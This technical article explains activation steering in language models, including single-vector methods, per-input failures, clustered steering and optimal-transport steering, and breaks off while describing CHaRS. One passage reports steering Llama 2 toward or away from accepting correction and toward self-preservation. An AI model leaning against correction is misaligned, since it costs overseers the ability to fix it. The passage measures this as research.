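# Activation steering with more than one fixed vector: clusters, classifier gates, concept erasure and non-linear maps

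## How steering with one vector works, and where it is imprecise

Activation steering methods change a language model's behaviour by editing its internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. In the simplest version, a researcher finds one vector that represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and adds it to the model's activations on every input. This takes a few hundred examples and almost no computation, but on a surprisingly large share of inputs it moves the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. Many of the more elaborate methods try to reduce this problem.

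A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an output from that vector and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention part first brings in information from other tokens through several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

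An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token, either in the residual stream at a given layer or in a single attention head. Much of the steering literature uses Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

To find a steering vector one needs a contrast set: examples that show the behaviour, together with examples that show its opposite or its absence. One runs the model on all of them, records the activation h at a chosen place, and takes the difference in means:

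v = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples)

Steering then replaces each activation at that place with

h' = h + alpha v

where alpha, the steering strength, is a number that the researcher sets. A negative alpha steers away from the behaviour. Neither v nor alpha depends on the input, so every input gets the same push.

### Two standard methods

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies this method to the residual stream at one layer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their contrast sets from multiple-choice questions. Each pair contains the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. They recorded the activations at the answer letters, subtracted one from the other within each pair, and averaged the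 differences. Because the two prompts differ by a single token, the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question. During generation, they added the vector to every token after the user's prompt. They tested every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

On 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the 13B model gave the corrigible answer (the one accepting correction or modification by people) an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with alpha = 1 and 0.45 with alpha = −1. For survival instinct, the three numbers were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. Sycophancy hardly changed. Its average was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so adding the sycophancy vector made the model very slightly less sycophantic.

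Large values of alpha degraded the text in open-ended answers, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to small ones. They judged the effect on general knowledge insignificant. The lowest score on their two-option version of MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, was 0.57, against 0.63 without steering. But guessing gives 0.50, so in the worst case steering removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

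Inference-time intervention (ITI) is more selective about where it pushes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted more truthful answers from LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and turned it into 5,918 question-answer pairs with a label for true or false. For every attention head they trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to tell true pairs from false ones by that head's activation at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the K heads with the most accurate probes, left all the others alone, and shifted each selected head by

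x' = x + alpha · sigma · theta

Here x is the head's activation, theta is a direction of length 1 for that head, and sigma is the standard deviation of the activations along theta, so alpha is in units of standard deviations. A search over settings gave K = 48 and alpha = 15.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. With 5% of the questions as data, ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, a setup with more data raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. As alpha grew, the score rose and then fell because the model declined more questions.

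Li and colleagues also compared several choices of theta, each at its best strength. The difference in means scored 42.3%, the probe's learned direction 34.8%, and a random direction 31.2%, barely above the unsteered model's 30.5%. So the direction that best detects truth in a classifier was rather poor for steering the model toward truthful answers.

ITI selects attention heads carefully, but it shifts them the same way for every input. The shifts add up to one constant vector per layer, which can go into the model's stored bias terms, adding almost no computation when the model runs.

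### The assumption that a concept is one direction

Both methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) considers the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, well supported. Braun considers the strong version, that all or nearly all features are, almost certainly false for transformers.

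Steering with one vector requires the feature to have the same direction in every context and to grow steadily with distance along it. Ideally, moving along that direction also leaves other features unchanged. When all three conditions hold, we can write any activation as h = r + c f, where f is the feature's direction, c measures how much of the feature is present, and r is everything else. Adding alpha f then changes only c, which becomes c + alpha.

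Li and colleagues found early evidence that a single direction does not fully capture truth. They trained a second probe on the same heads, with its direction constrained to be orthogonal to the first probe's. If truth were a single direction, the second probe should have performed no better than chance. It did better, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace of several dimensions.

### How the effect varies from input to input

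Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse the effect one input at a time, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested CAA on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 multiple-choice datasets that cover personas, opinions and risky dispositions. For each question, they subtracted the logit (the model's raw score) of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability.

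A slope of 2, for instance, means one more unit of alpha raises the desired answer's lead by 2 logits, which multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 7.4. A slope of 0 means the vector has no effect. On some inputs the slope is negative, so the vector makes the desired answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them. Some datasets with a low median steerability had two separate groups of inputs, one steerable and one anti-steerable. Averaging over both groups shows a weak positive effect and hides that the method fails systematically.

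Part of the variation comes from the position of the desired answer. Tan and colleagues balanced the contrast sets so that the desired answer appeared equally often under A and B, and was equally often "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The vector still worked better when the desired answer was in one position than in the other, and the favoured position changed from dataset to dataset. This effect accounts for much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

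Whether a behaviour can be steered seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would be an identical ranking). Steerability also carried over fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation with the original setting was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though steering had a weaker effect on average. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

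These 2024 results show that single-vector steering can fail on a large minority of inputs. They come from multiple-choice tests on two models that are now old and small by current standards, so they don't measure how often steering fails in a current model's free-form answers.

### Two geometric predictors of failure

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the model's activations. They used CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets, each with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions. At alpha = 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

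Of seven ways of writing the training prompts for the contrast sets, none clearly steered better than the others. The prompts varied in whether they included explicit instructions, worked examples and the answer already filled in. Datasets that steered badly with one prompt type tended to steer badly with all of them, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

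The problem is that in some datasets few individual cases resemble the mean, not that the mean is poorly estimated. Braun, whose master's thesis extends the same experiments, found that in most datasets vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

The first predictor is the dataset's agreement. For each training pair, let d be the positive activation minus the negative one, so that v is the average of all the d's. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between d and v. In the six most steerable datasets, the d's mostly pointed along v, while in the six least steerable they scattered, some at right angles to v. Datasets with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

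Braun's thesis also compares the average length of the d's with the length of their mean, v. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes v shorter. The d's were on average about 2 times as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than 4 times as long in the least steerable. The average component of the d's along v always equals the length of v, so if the d's have similar lengths, as they did here, their average cosine with v is about 1 divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least steerable.

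Even 0.5 is far from what a single shared direction would give. Some of the gap probably comes from the answer tokens. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that activations separate by answer letter for every behaviour. In a balanced set, the letter's contribution flips sign from pair to pair, so it cancels out of v but still lengthens every d.

The second predictor is the separation of the two classes along the steering direction. One projects every activation onto the line through the two class means and computes

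d' = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Where d' is high, the classes form two distinct humps, and a constant shift carries most of the negative hump onto the positive one. Where it is low, the humps overlap, and an activation's position on the line reveals little about which class it belongs to. Across the 36 datasets d' correlated with all the measures of steering success.

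Braun repeated the measurement along directions learned by two kinds of linear classifier, and there the classes hardly overlapped, even in a dataset that steers badly. But each classifier was separating the same 1,000 activations it was trained on, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier can almost always separate that few points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that the concept is cleanly present and that the difference in means misses it.

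The evidence for both predictors comes from one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions, and Braun states that the findings are correlations. Poor agreement and poor steering could both occur because the model has no single coherent direction for the behaviour. The predictors are still useful for diagnosis, since anyone with a contrast set can compute them before steering.

### A worked example

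A two-dimensional example shows how an accurately measured vector can be wrong for every input. Suppose the negative examples form two clusters of equal size, centred at (0,0) and (4,0). Their positive counterparts, also of equal size, are centred at (0,2) and (6,0). The first negative cluster needs a shift of (0,2), and the second needs a shift of (2,0).

The mean of the negatives is (2,0) and the mean of the positives is (3,1), so v = (1,1). With alpha = 1:

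| Negative cluster | After steering | Target | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) | √2 ≈ 1.4 |
| (4,0) | (5,1) | (6,0) | √2 ≈ 1.4 |

Each cluster started 2 units from its target and ends about 1.4 away. Tuning alpha cannot reduce this distance, because the squared distance from either cluster to its target is alpha² + (2 − alpha)², which is smallest at alpha = 1. No other vector would bring both clusters closer than this either, since (1,1) is midway between the two shifts they need and moving towards one means moving away from the other.

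The problem shows up in both of Braun's predictors. The cosine similarity between v and each of the needed shifts is 0.71. Along v, the negative cluster at (4,0) lies at 2.8, further in the positive direction than the positive cluster at (0,2), which lies at 1.4. If we ignore the spread within the clusters, d' is only 1.

A small change to the example produces anti-steerable inputs. If the second positive cluster is at (6,−3) instead of (6,0), the difference in means becomes (1,−0.5). The first cluster should move up by 2, but steering now moves it down and leaves it about 2.7 from its target, compared with 2 without steering.

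### Four faults

**The right direction differs by input.** This is the fault in the example, and it has the best evidence, because Braun and colleagues found low agreement among the differences wherever steering was unreliable. A separate vector for each cluster would completely remove the fault in the example.

**The right strength differs by input.** In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose criticise CAA for not accounting for how much of the behaviour is already present. The same alpha can therefore leave different inputs at different levels of the behaviour. If the target is (0,2), for example, an activation at (0,1) needs half the push of one at (0,0). Braun found that the activation differences between opposite answers to the same question cluster around one length in both steerable and unsteerable datasets, and concluded that inconsistent direction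 matters more than inconsistent magnitude. But those lengths don't show where a new input starts, so they don't fully answer the criticism.

**Some inputs should not be steered.** Steering pushes an activation already at (0,2) to (1,3), away from where it belonged. It also shifts activations on inputs where the behaviour never comes up. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthfulness, its prediction loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48, even though most of that text had nothing to do with misconceptions.

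**The path from one class to the other may be curved.** Adding alpha v moves every activation along a straight line in the same direction. Suppose that a model's normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and that steering should move an activation from (1,0) to (0,1). Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5,0.5), the activation is only 0.71 from the centre, in a region the later layers were not trained on. Some models appear to have curved representations. The studies by Tan and Braun are not evidence of this, because the differences can point in different directions even when every path is straight, as in the four-cluster example.

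## Choosing one of several vectors by cluster

When different inputs need to move in different directions, a researcher can prepare several steering vectors and pick one for each input. The researcher sorts the activations in the contrast set into clusters and computes a vector for each cluster. While the model runs, its current activation determines which vector to add. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six language models and four kinds of behaviour. On TruthfulQA, its method gained about twice as much on average as ITI, though half of that average gain comes from one small model.

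### From clusters to directions

IDEEA (input-dependent steering via activation cluster matching) records activations and selects attention heads as ITI does, but it computes several directions per selected head instead of one.

The centroids come from running k-means separately on the positive and negative activations. K-means starts with n provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final centres are the centroids. Because the result depends on the starting centres, Wang, Li and colleagues run k-means ten times and keep the tightest clustering. They use the same n, between 2 and 6, for both sets of activations.

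Next, one pairs each negative centroid N with a positive centroid P, using every centroid once. Each pair gives a direction v = P − N. The best pairing is the one whose directions agree most with one another, so one maximises

S = sum over all i < j of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

Each term is the cosine similarity between two of the n directions. The rationale is that all the clusters concern the same concept, so the directions from its absence to its presence should be broadly similar.

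Finding the best pairing exactly means trying all n! of them, because the value of any one pair depends on all the others. Six clusters have 720 pairings, ten have 3.6 million, and fifteen have over a trillion, and the search has to run for every head. For larger n, one can compare each direction with the mean of all n directions rather than with the others. This mean is the same for every pairing, because it equals the mean of the positive centroids minus the mean of the negative ones. Each possible pair therefore has a score that doesn't depend on the other pairs, and a standard algorithm can find the best combination in time that grows as n³. In general, this mean equals the ordinary difference in means only when the clusters are of equal size, although Wang, Li and colleagues treat the two as equal.

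In the four-cluster example, there are just two pairings:

| Pairing | Directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (0,2), and (4,0) to (6,0) | (0,2) and (2,0) | 0 |
| (0,0) to (6,0), and (4,0) to (0,2) | (6,0) and (−4,2) | −0.89 |

The objective selects the upper pairing. Adding its directions at full length moves each cluster exactly to its target, whereas the single vector (1,1) left each 1.4 away.

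The method fails if the second cluster has a different target. Suppose the second positive cluster is at (4,−1) instead of (6,0). The clusters then need shifts of (0,2) and (0,−1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1. The wrong pairing gives shifts of (4,−1) and (−4,2), with a cosine similarity of −0.98, so the method chooses the wrong pairing and sends each cluster to the other's target. The method assumes that a concept's shifts point in similar directions, and this assumption is least safe when the needed shifts conflict.

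### Picking a direction for each input

IDEEA has two rules for choosing among the n directions. The nearest-cluster rule finds the centroid closest to the current activation, among the positive and negative ones together, and uses the direction attached to it. The min-perp rule compares the directions with the activation a itself and picks the v with the shortest component perpendicular to a, that is, the smallest value of

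|v − ((v · a) / (a · a)) a|

The aim is to change the activation's direction as little as possible, on the view that the direction carries much of the activation's meaning. Taken literally, the formula gives the same score to a v that points in the opposite direction to a as to one that points in the same direction. It also favours short vectors, unless they are all scaled to the same length first.

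Either way, the head then receives the chosen direction at the usual strength alpha. This is a hard assignment, so each activation gets exactly one cluster's vector. The method chooses a vector separately for each token and each selected head, so a single answer can involve many combinations of vectors.

In the example, the nearest-cluster rule correctly assigns (0,2) to activations around (0,0) and (2,0) to those around (4,0). Min-perp also chooses correctly at (4,0), where (2,0) has no perpendicular component, but it is unreliable around (0,0). For an activation at (0.3,0.1), the correct vector is (0,2), but min-perp picks (2,0) because its perpendicular component is 0.6, compared with 1.9 for (0,2). Min-perp depends on where the origin lies, and Wang, Li and colleagues treat the origin as meaningless.

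Both rules add a vector to every input. For example, an activation already at the target (0,2) is closest to that positive centroid, so the nearest-cluster rule adds (0,2) and moves it to (0,4).

### Results on TruthfulQA

Wang, Li and colleagues fitted clusters and directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other half. Two fine-tuned language models judged each answer, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. The researchers repeatedly chose settings on four fifths of the test questions and scored the remaining fifth, so that the search for settings would not inflate the scores. The baselines included SEA (spectral editing of activations), which projects activations onto selected subspaces instead of adding a vector.

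The table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers, in per cent:

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
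| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 |
| Average relative gain | | 16.2 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 34.2 |

The nearest-cluster rule gained 28.5% on average. SEA scored higher than both versions of IDEEA on Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. One of the two IDEEA versions scored highest on each of the other four models, but neither did so on all four. The nearest-cluster rule scored highest on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where min-perp scored below ITI.

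Half of the 34.2% average gain also comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low start. Without that model, min-perp's average gain is 20% and SEA's is 21%. IDEEA's advantage over SEA is therefore that it improved every model's score, while SEA raised some scores a great deal and slightly lowered one.

ITI lowered the score on Llama 2 7B, but this result probably understates how well the method can do. Its best setting there used the fewest heads and the lowest strength in the search. At zero strength, ITI leaves the model unsteered, so searching lower strengths would have recovered at least most of the loss.

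Much of the improvement came from the model answering more questions. On Llama 2 7B, min-perp raised the share of informative answers from 63.0% to 84.8%, while the share of truthful answers went from 93.7% to 92.9%. Refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5% of all answers to 8.1% with min-perp, 14.4% with the nearest-cluster rule, 7.6% with SEA and 15.4% with CAA. The unsteered model already avoided falsehoods, largely by declining to answer, so its truthfulness had little room to improve.

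Wang, Li and colleagues explain ITI's poor result by saying that a single direction pushes chat models into refusing. Their own counts for Llama 2 7B don't fit this well. Under ITI, refusals fell to 30.6%, while the share of answers that were uninformative but not refusals rose from 0.5% to 14.5%.

### Social choices, politics and toxicity

The remaining tests used Llama 3 8B. In the dictator game, the model chooses one of two ways to split money with an anonymous partner. The researchers steered it towards four traits (competitiveness, dislike of inequality, self-interest and concern for total welfare) and used regression to estimate how strongly each trait shaped its choices in 1,200 responses.

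The nearest-cluster rule raised these estimates by 292% on average, min-perp by 262% and ITI by 269%. The percentages are large mainly because two traits started near zero. A system prompt that only named the trait, such as "you are a competitive person", raised the estimates by 272%, and one that described how such a person decides raised them by 460%. Wang, Li and colleagues count the detailed prompt as an artificial upper bound because it states the criterion of the test. But for someone who wants the behaviour, writing that prompt is a good option and easier than steering. The nearest-cluster rule's small lead over ITI is uncertain, since the researchers chose the settings and measured the effect on the same responses.

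The political polarity test measured how often steering turned a left-leaning opinion into a right-leaning one. The rate was 50.6% for min-perp, 46.2% for the nearest-cluster rule, 45.6% for CAA, 36.6% for ITI and 12.0% without steering. The top three scores varied by 5 to 8 points between test splits, too much to rank those methods reliably.

On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of safe responses was 74.0% without steering, 79.1% with ITI, 78.9% with min-perp and 84.7% with the nearest-cluster rule. The directions came from a different dataset than the test prompts, and broken or off-topic text did not count as safe. The best result, 91.7%, came from adding a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that decomposes activations into many specific features, but the same kind of method almost never succeeded on political polarity.

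### Which parts of the method matter

On Llama 2 7B, the score peaked at five or six clusters, the top of the range. But across six models and two selection rules, the best count was two or three in eight of twelve cases. On Gemma 2 9B, it was six for min-perp and two for the nearest-cluster rule. If these heads had a natural number of clusters, the best counts would probably agree more.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tried a variant without the pairing, in which each input moves along the difference between its nearest positive centroid and its nearest negative centroid. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 3.3 points on average. In the altered example above, with the second target at (4,−1), this variant would find the right shift for both clusters, unlike the cosine pairing. In the experiments on TruthfulQA, such conflicts seem to be less of a problem than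 the noise from choosing freely among n² directions.

A further variant sets the number of clusters automatically, and separately for the two sides of each head. It uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's mean distance a to its own cluster with its mean distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette of a point = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. Choosing the cluster counts that maximise it lowered the score by another 4.1 points on average, so the tightest, best-separated clusters are evidently not the most useful for steering. On Llama 3 8B, this variant scored 63.8% and the one without pairing scored 66.3%, both below the unsteered model's 68.9%.

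None of these comparisons tests the choice of direction on its own. A good control would assign the same paired directions to inputs at random, but the study does not include one.

K-means returns the number of clusters requested, whether or not the data contain distinct groups. *Curveball Steering* (2026) offers some independent evidence that they do. Using a non-linear method, it found that the shifts computed for individual inputs formed distinct groups for corrigible behaviour. But the inconsistent cluster counts and the failure of the silhouette score would also be consistent with the needed direction changing gradually across the space. Clusters would still help in that case, by roughly approximating the change.

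### Earlier and parallel methods

*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used clustering for steering before IDEEA did. Its method, ACT, also aims at truthfulness. For each TruthfulQA question, ACT subtracts the mean activation of the false answers from the mean activation of the true ones, then runs k-means on these differences. This avoids the pairing problem, because each difference connects a positive with its own negative. IDEEA discards this pairing when it clusters the positive and negative activations separately.

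ACT then trains a separate set of probes for each cluster and uses each set to select its own 24 heads. It does not choose between clusters. A selected head receives

a' = a + sum over clusters c of alpha (1 − p_c(a) + beta) v_c

where p_c(a) is the probability, according to cluster c's probe, that the activation is truthful, v_c is that cluster's direction, and alpha and beta are constants. The less truthful the activation looks to a cluster's probe, the more of that cluster's vector it gets.

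On LLaMA-7B, with half of the questions as data and three clusters, ACT raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score from 23.1% to 42.3%. A single vector at constant strength reached 27.6%. Varying only the strength gave 29.7%, and using several vectors at constant strength gave 40.4%, so most of the gain came with the additional vectors. Using three clusters edits more heads, and the vectors add up, but the full method changed the model's output probabilities slightly less than the single vector did. This is evidence against the gain being simply a result of stronger steering.

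Wang, Chen and colleagues also had ten experts check the answers. For the unsteered LLaMA-7B, the experts rated 23.4% of answers truthful, close to the automated judge's 24.0%. For the steered model, the experts rated 47.9% truthful and the judge 58.0%, so the judge overstated the improvement by about 10 points. IDEEA's TruthfulQA scores come entirely from automated judges, though different ones, and the *IDEEA* experiments don't directly compare IDEEA with ACT.

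Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, clustered the differences in activations between prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and neutral prompts. They projected the input's activation onto each cluster's mean difference and added the sum of the projections. With neutral prompts, Llama 3 8B solved 68% of a set of school maths problems without steering, 74% with the difference in means and 78% with this method. Results were mixed on five tasks from another benchmark.

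The cluster directions in that study were only 8 to 22 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.99). If k directions all lie close to one unit vector u, the sum of the projections is roughly k (h · u) u, which amounts to steering along a single direction with a strength that depends on the input. The gain over the difference in means may therefore have little to do with the separate reasoning strategies that Kayan and Zhang take the clusters to represent.

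Clusters make a bigger difference when the inputs are more varied. *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) steers models that process images and text on four tasks: counting objects and judging spatial relations, distance and depth. It forms five clusters within each task and represents each cluster by its medoid, the member closest to all the others. It then steers each new input with a weighted mixture of the vectors from the three most similar medoids.

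On LLaVA-v1.5, a 7B model, this raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 68.0%, while the researchers' run of ACT reached only 51.1%. With a single centre instead of several, accuracy fell to 39.5%, below the unsteered model. Qwen2-VL started from a much higher baseline and gained less, rising from 77.4% to 80.8%.

Chen and colleagues report that, for distance and depth, the directions of different clusters are almost at right angles, with average cosine similarities of 0.03 and 0.06. But each direction comes from a single example. Differences from single examples are noisy and would point in quite different directions even without clusters, so the clusters conflict less than these similarities suggest. The ablation is better evidence that several centres matter.

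Clustering can also be used to clean the contrast set before computing a single vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) groups contrast pairs by how well they agree and excludes outliers. For one concept, excluding outliers helped one model but made steering worse on Gemma 3 27B, apparently because the larger model benefited from the variety. The paper recommends running a small pilot test before using clusters. Clustering passed this test for 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

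### Data, drift and borders between clusters

Splitting a contrast set makes each vector noisier. With six equal clusters, each centroid averages a sixth of the examples, so its random error is about 2.4 (√6) times that of the overall mean, if the spread within a cluster is similar to the overall spread. In the dictator game, IDEEA had 100 synthetic responses per side for each trait. Six clusters would leave about 17 in each, far fewer than the 150 pairs at which Braun found single vectors to be stable. With ACT's smallest training set, 40 questions, some clusters contained only one or two samples, and the researchers had to duplicate data to train the probes. Chen and colleagues also found that using too many clusters left too few examples in each for distance judgements.

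Editing several layers may also lead IDEEA to match an activation to the wrong centroid. It computes its centroids from an unsteered model, but once it has shifted a head in an early layer, the heads in later layers receive activations unlike those it clustered. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this drift but have not measured it. They suggest applying their method at a single layer, as CAA does, which would avoid it.

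Choosing a vector by cluster adds little computation. For a 7B model, collecting the activations takes about 5 minutes on one GPU, and clustering and pairing take under 30 minutes on a CPU for each value of n. During generation, each selected head compares its activation with at most a dozen centroids. Unlike ITI's constant shifts, these choices can't be built into the model's bias terms, but the added computation is tiny compared with the model's own. ACT, which evaluates several probes per head, lengthened a run through TruthfulQA by 2%.

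Whether the gains carry over to current models is unknown. IDEEA's six models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that steering alone did not work well on models larger than 7B, because larger models declined to answer more questions. When the prompt also included worked examples, ACT added 7.1 points on the 7B model and 1.6 points on the 65B model.

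Hard assignment also makes steering change abruptly at the border between clusters. In the four-cluster example, the border between the two negative clusters runs halfway between their centroids. The nearest-cluster rule moves an activation at (1.9,0) to (1.9,2) and one at (2.1,0) to (4.1,0), so two activations that were 0.2 apart end up 3.0 apart. A small change in wording could move an input across the border. Using several clusters at once makes the change more gradual, but it can dilute the right vector. In validation tests of *MAST*, using only the nearest cluster gave the best average accuracy, 72.3%, but accuracy on distance judgements fell to 26.7%, so *MAST* uses a mixture of three clusters.

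## Blending cluster vectors with optimal transport

To avoid abrupt changes at the borders between clusters, a steering method can mix the vectors of several clusters, giving more weight to those near the current activation. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) derives such a method, CHaRS, from optimal transport theory. In the paper's tests, CHaRS reduced toxic text more than an earlier transport method did. In an independent test, however, CHaRS steered almost exactly like a single vector when run with the settings in its released code.

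### Steering as the cheapest move

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, usually the average squared distance that points move. A map T moves each point x to T(x), and the moved points together must follow the target distribution. In steering, the source is the distribution of activations for the negative examples, with mean m₁, and the target is the distribution for the positive examples, with mean m₂.

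For any map, the cost splits into two parts:

average of |T(x) − x|² = |average of (T(x) − x)|² + variance of (T(x) − x)

The average move is always m₂ − m₁, because the moved points must have mean m₂. The average squared distance moved is therefore at least |m₂ − m₁|², and a map reaches this minimum only if it moves every point by the same vector. When the two distributions differ only in position, this constant shift carries one onto the other, so it is the optimal map.

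Two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) have the same shape when their covariances are equal. The covariance is the matrix that records how far the points spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. So adding the difference in means at alpha = 1 is optimal transport between two Gaussians with equal covariance. If the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ differ, the optimal map is affine:

T(x) = m₂ + A (x − m₁)

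A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

The matrix A stretches or squeezes the source until its covariance matches the target's. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, then T(x) = 3 + 2x, which sends −1 to 1 and 1 to 5. The constant shift sends them to 2 and 4, which matches the target's mean but gives only half its standard deviation.

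### Linear-AcT: one distribution on each side

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a map of this kind to each coordinate of the activation separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts the n source values and the n target values of a coordinate, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line T(a) = omega a + beta through the pairs by least squares. With ã and b̃ for the sorted values after subtracting their means m_a and m_b,

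omega = sum of (ã b̃) / sum of ã²

beta = m_b − omega m_a

The paper's formula has b̃² in the denominator, which appears to be a mistake. For source values −1, 0, 1 and target values 1, 3, 5, the least-squares line is 3 + 2a, as in the example above, but the printed formula gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 2.

The strength lambda blends the old value with the new one, (1 − lambda) a + lambda T(a), so lambda = 1 means full transport. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, each on activations that the earlier maps have changed. Fixing omega at 1 leaves only a shift by the difference in means, which they call Mean-AcT.

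Stretching the coordinates, as Linear-AcT does, added little on language models. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with Mean-AcT and 1.35% with Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT scored slightly higher on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, with 26.0% against 25.1% on Gemma and 33.2% against 32.9% on Llama. In image generation, Linear-AcT raised the share of pictures showing a requested style from about 12% to about 95% on one model, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt.

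Rodríguez and colleagues don't consider distributions with several peaks, arguing that most activations have only one. But they looked at coordinates one at a time, and clusters that are separate in the full space can overlap in every coordinate.

### How CHaRS blends the shifts

CHaRS replaces the single Gaussian on each side with a mixture of K clusters. As in IDEEA, k-means runs separately on the source and target activations. This gives source centroids a_i, target centroids b_j, and the share of examples in each cluster.

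A soft pairing then decides how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. The cost of a pair is the squared distance C_ij = |a_i − b_j|². The pairing is a table P of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to the source shares and whose columns add up to the target shares. Among all such tables, CHaRS uses the one that minimises

sum of P_ij C_ij + lambda · sum of P_ij log P_ij

Here lambda is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the strength in Linear-AcT. A small lambda gives a nearly optimal pairing, and a large one spreads every source cluster over all the targets. To find the table, Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from exp(−C_ij / lambda), scales the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and repeats until both sets of sums are correct.

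While the model runs, a radial kernel measures how close the current activation x is to each source centroid:

k(x, a_i) = exp(−|x − a_i|² / (2 sigma²))

The bandwidth sigma sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The steered activation is

x' = x + alpha · [sum of P_ij k(x, a_i) (b_j − a_i)] / [sum of P_ij k(x, a_i)]

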